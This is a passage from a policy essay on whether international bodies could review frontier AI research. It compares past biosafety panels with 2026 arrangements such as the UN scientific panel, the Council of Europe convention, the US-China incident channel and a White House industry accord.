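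The quickest answers came from small groups looking at one question. Delays usually came from waiting for an annual meeting, a lawsuit or a government policy, rather than from the reviewers' reading. A two-week review by an AI panel is therefore not absurd, but the panel would have to sit all year round. It would also have far more to read. The recombinant DNA committee was struggling in the early 1990s and got through its later caseload by debating fewer and fewer proposals, but an AI panel might face hundreds of hard ones a year.

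The panels were inconsistent. The biosecurity board changed its mind within months, and the recombinant DNA committee moved from a near tie to unanimity on one proposal. Some of this is to their credit, since the proposal had improved and the flu papers had become clearer. But neither panel had worked out its criteria before it faced a hard case, so outsiders could not tell whether new evidence or new pressure had changed its decision.

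These panels usually asked for changes to a project and then agreed to it, and they almost never refused one permanently. The lasting refusals were in rules written in advance. The 1976 guidelines prohibited five kinds of experiment, later guidelines required the recombinant DNA committee not to accept proposals to alter genes that children would inherit, and the 2026 policy cuts off funding for seven kinds of result.

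Panels had more influence than their records of approvals suggest, though it may be partly fair to call the smallpox committee a rubber stamp. Those records leave out the experiments that scientists never proposed because they expected a refusal. Cline probably would not have gone to Italy and Israel if he had thought the committee would approve his plan. Panels also sometimes demanded substantial changes, such as cutting the frost experiment from six sites to one. A treaty body that wanted to prevent some AI research entirely should still prohibit it in its rules and leave the panel to handle exceptions and conditions.

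### Why researchers obeyed

Researchers mostly obeyed where somebody controlled the money or the materials. NIH could ruin a university biologist by withdrawing funds, so its guidelines worked almost like law in universities, but about half of the companies stayed outside them. WHO's committee oversees research on the smallpox virus, whose known stocks are kept in two guarded laboratories. Nobody controls seawater or iron sulphate, the materials for ocean fertilization, so the Canadian company could go ahead by hiring a boat. The LOHAFEX experiment stopped when told to because it depended on a government ship.

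Scientists have also paused research for reasons other than funders' control of money. They observed the pause of 1974 before any agency had guidelines to enforce, and about 40 flu researchers stopped their own experiments for a year in 2012. Both groups were small, and their members knew each other and feared that politicians would do something worse. The biologists at Asilomar also had an incentive to accept precautions, because doing so let them get back to work. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would give most frontier AI researchers no such incentive, because it is meant to stop their work for years.

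AI research shares some of the features that made control possible. The largest training runs need thousands of chips, which a treaty body could withhold much as WHO withholds the smallpox virus. This would probably let it control large experiments even at companies that need no public money. University researchers depend on grants and shared computers, so funders could require them to register their plans without any new law.

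The resemblance to biology doesn't hold for small AI experiments. A company can pay for them itself, and the draft treaty would leave the hardware for many of them unmonitored. Just as mail-order DNA reduced the need for the guarded smallpox stocks, better algorithms let people get a dangerous result with fewer of the chips that inspectors guard. The AI field is also far bigger than the one that met at Asilomar, so the informal pressure that united 140 biologists there would be much weaker.

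Evidence also tended to lead the older panels to loosen their oversight. Recombinant DNA turned out to be safer than its inventors had feared, so the committee could hand routine work to local committees and later give up its own reviews with little apparent harm. AI methods can become more dangerous as the field advances, so an AI panel would sometimes have to take back work it had already handed to local committees, which none of the older panels ever had to do. When American policy on virus research became stricter in 2014 and again in 2025, the White House ordered a pause before the reviewers became involved.

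## Whether governments would give a body these powers

A president can halt research at home by signing an order, as the White House did with virus experiments in 2025, but a treaty body has only the powers that governments give it. By December 2026 governments had set up several bodies to study and discuss AI, and some had signed a treaty on it, but none had let an international body decide which AI research its laboratories may do.

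### Experts who may inform but not prescribe

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. Its 40 members, two of them American and two Chinese, serve in a personal capacity. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

The panel released its first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), on 1 July 2026. Its members conclude that AI capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them. They cite a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, leading systems could complete tasks three to eight times as long by the next annual report.

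The panel also describes an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's, in which the evidence policymakers need may arrive too late to use. The panel can shorten the wait for evidence, though it can't remove the dilemma. It plans to publish thematic briefs as developments arise, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

The panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", a phrase the UN's climate scientists have long used. It could therefore publish a brief showing that a new training method had cut the compute needed for a dangerous model by 90%. But it could not tell governments to lower a compute threshold in response, or lower one itself. It also has no right to demand a company's records, so it will probably see less of the laboratories' unpublished methods than METR saw at Anthropic.

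Governments discussed the panel's findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue is open to every UN member but cannot adopt binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had told governments "Do not wait" when the panel's report came out, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

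Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, also leads the older International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. About thirty governments nominated advisers to it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The writers decided that a year was too long to wait, so they published two short updates in between, one on new capabilities in October 2025 and one on safeguards about six weeks later. They could work that fast because they controlled the content and did not need the governments to approve each sentence.

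Researchers at Oxford have proposed pairing a council of states with a small committee of experts. The experts could keep the evidence up to date between the council's meetings, but would have no power to make decisions. The weakness is that a council that doesn't want to act can leave the experts' warning off its agenda. The founders could reduce this problem by requiring the council to meet within thirty days of a warning and to publish its reasons if it did nothing. That would put some pressure on governments without giving the experts a vote.

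### A binding convention that mostly leaves research out

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, has produced the first binding international treaty on AI. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed this framework convention on the day it opened for signature in September 2024, and Canada and Japan followed in early 2025. China did not take part in the negotiations.

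The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. Few ratifications are required, but at the end of 2025, more than a year after the first signatures, the convention still did not have enough.

Once the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is in force, its conference of the parties may discuss problems in applying it, recommend how to interpret it, exchange information about new technology and help to settle disputes. The conference may also propose amendments, but the Committee of Ministers must approve each one and every party must then accept it. A single government could therefore block a change indefinitely, and the conference has no quicker procedure for technical matters.

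It would have few technical matters to decide. The convention requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they or companies use AI, and it contains no compute threshold. It does not apply to research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with any of these. The university group with the cheaper training method and the company that trains on scattered computers would both fall outside it. The heart laboratory might come under it once it began to test its model on patients, but the concern would then be the patients' rights, not what the method could do for a general-purpose model.

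### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

An AI treaty depends more on the United States and China than on all other countries. The UN panel cites estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. A compute threshold accepted by every country except these two would cover about a tenth of that computing power.

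The two governments had agreed on one point in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and AI came up each time.

Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the United States and China agreed at their May summit in Beijing to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials defended the talks as a way for Washington to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason to talk, but it would appeal just as much to a government that did not intend to accept limits.

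China and the US held the first round of the dialogue in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the two countries made the dialogue regular and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. In both, the dialogue's purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

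The channel still needed a definition of an incident. According to a Chinese commentary, 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), the main unsettled question is who decides whether an event is serious enough to report. China wanted equal terms, so that the United States could not set the threshold alone. A review panel would face a similar disagreement over "materially" and "dramatically", but with more at stake, since a ruling in the channel only leads to a message to the other government.

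Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, went further in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to share their methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would help a future treaty body a good deal. If American and Chinese officials ran the same tests, they could more easily agree on what a given amount of training compute could now produce, and therefore on when to lower a threshold. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

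The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Bessent said on television afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no such agreement and reports only that Xi called for more coordination on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. An agreement that appears in only one side's account is a weak basis for inspections.

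Trump had spoken to the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in the same city earlier that day. He called AI almost completely good, with some bad elements that needed careful management, and said his government opposed anything that would "control and stifle" it. According to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), he said he was against "robust regulation" and would not allow it. Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) gives the phrase as "globalist regulation", which, unlike IANS's version, singles out international bodies. That wording fits well with his government's earlier statements. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

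The two countries also kept competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres. Bessent argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. A government that believes this will see a shared limit on training as a threat to its safety. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) expected the leaders to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

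### What the companies signed at the White House

On 29 September 2026, four days after Xi's visit to Washington ended, Trump and the leaders of American technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The accord is called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, and the companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

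Under the four-point accord, each company promises, among other things, to adopt internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to check that the controls work, and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would watch over it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text leaves open making these steps law later. Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, said at the same event that how to deal with the risks was still under discussion.

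External auditors would be a real improvement if they saw enough and could publish what they found. They might also train people a treaty panel would need, who know how a frontier laboratory works but don't depend on one for a career. But under these commitments the auditors check a company's controls, not whether an experiment should go ahead. A company that stopped cooperating would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

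The accord also covers only companies that chose to sign. It resembles the soft law that Marchant prefers, and the signatories agreed to it within weeks of a surge of public worry about AI, sooner than any legislature could have passed a statute or any treaty could have come into force. That speed supports his argument, but the accord's limited reach weakens it, since a Chinese laboratory has no reason to follow promises that American executives made to their president.

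### The price of speed and force together

| Arrangement | How soon it can react | What it can require | Who has accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Briefs as developments arise | Nothing | Most UN members, over an American vote against |
| International AI Safety Report | Updates every few weeks or months | Nothing | About thirty governments |
| US–China incident channel | Within hours, if it works | Perhaps a warning, on terms still unsettled | The United States and China |
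| White House commitment | As soon as each company chooses | Nothing by law | Six American companies |
| Council of Europe convention | Probably years for an amendment | Protection of rights, with most research left out | Mainly European governments and their allies, many only by signing |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | The same day in an emergency | Limits on training, chips and research | Nobody |

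Governments have accepted fast bodies that only advise and a slow one that makes binding rules, as one would expect if they were protecting their freedom to act. They can ignore bad advice. Binding rules restrict them more, but a government that can refuse each amendment knows the most it will ever have to give up. If a body could bind governments quickly, they would have to trust its future decisions about an unpredictable technology.

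States do sometimes accept such powers. The drug commission changes binding lists by majority vote, and the anti-doping list takes effect unless two thirds of UNESCO's parties object. But no powerful country thought its security or economy depended on nitazenes or meldonium, whereas many governments believe AI will matter for both.

The draft tries to limit how much control the two countries that matter most would give up by granting each of them a veto. All other countries would have to obey limits they cannot vote on. Some might still think this fair. The UN panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A government that can neither build nor inspect such a model gives up little by promising not to train one, and it would gain some assurance about what the two leading countries were doing. France and Britain would find these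 terms harder to accept, since they have their own AI companies and hold vetoes on the UN Security Council.

Governments would more readily let a body make quick, binding decisions on a narrow subject. For instance, they might let it decide how to count the compute in an unusual training run, but only advise on research. They could widen its powers if it used them well. But the body would start with binding power where it is least needed, because the rules on research would become obsolete fastest.

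### Whether a disaster would change their minds

People who are optimistic about a treaty reply that governments' present attitudes are a poor guide, because they could change suddenly. The United States and the Soviet Union had discussed a nuclear test ban for years without result before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. By the following June they had agreed on a direct line between their capitals, and by October 1963 a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere was in force. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered every country to make financing terrorism a crime, and the order was binding without any parliament having to ratify it.

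AI may already have supplied a small example. According to the commentary in 虎嗅网, CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that American military analysts had used an AI chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship, and that it produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and troops were ready to board when a senior analyst realised that the report was baseless. American and Chinese negotiators met two days after the story appeared, and within a week they had their incident channel. The connection is the commentary's inference from the dates, and neither government has confirmed it.

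Sceptics can point out that in each of these episodes, frightened governments quickly accepted something that required them to give up little. A mistake that might have led to fighting between two nuclear powers resulted in, at most, a telephone line and an argument about when to use it. The test ban of 1963 left both countries free to test underground, and they did so hundreds of times. The Security Council's order in 2001 was aimed at terrorists, whom none of the Council's permanent members wanted to protect.

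The closest precedent for a body with the powers in the draft is discouraging. In June 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work and could punish violations, with no country able to veto the punishment. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto or admit inspectors on those terms while the Americans still had bombs, and the Americans would not give up their bombs until the system was working. The United States and China could easily reach the same impasse over data centres, even if each could veto the body's decisions, because the country that is ahead has more to lose by stopping first.

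A disaster might also lead governments to speed up AI research instead of agreeing to restrict it. If a Chinese model caused widespread damage in the United States, many Americans would conclude that their own laboratories had to move faster, as Bessent already argues about cyberattacks. China might draw the same conclusion from an American accident. The disaster that supporters of a treaty fear most would leave no time to sign one afterwards.

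The sceptics are probably right about the next year or two. Trump's government objects to regulation at home and voted against a panel that can't even make recommendations, so it is very unlikely to give inspectors the power to refuse an American training run. But the optimists are right that opinions can change faster than institutions can be built, which is a reason to prepare the institution first. Governments agreed on a nuclear warning convention within five months of the Chernobyl accident, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on the subject the year before. After a serious AI accident, when delay would do the most harm, negotiators could save months by starting from a draft that no government would sign today.

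The incident channel could serve some of the same purposes if the two governments defined an incident broadly enough. If they had to warn each other whenever a training run gave a model a dangerous ability that its developers had not expected, officials in both countries would get some practice in deciding what counts as dangerous. Each government would also find out whether the other's warnings were honest before anyone asked it to accept a limit.
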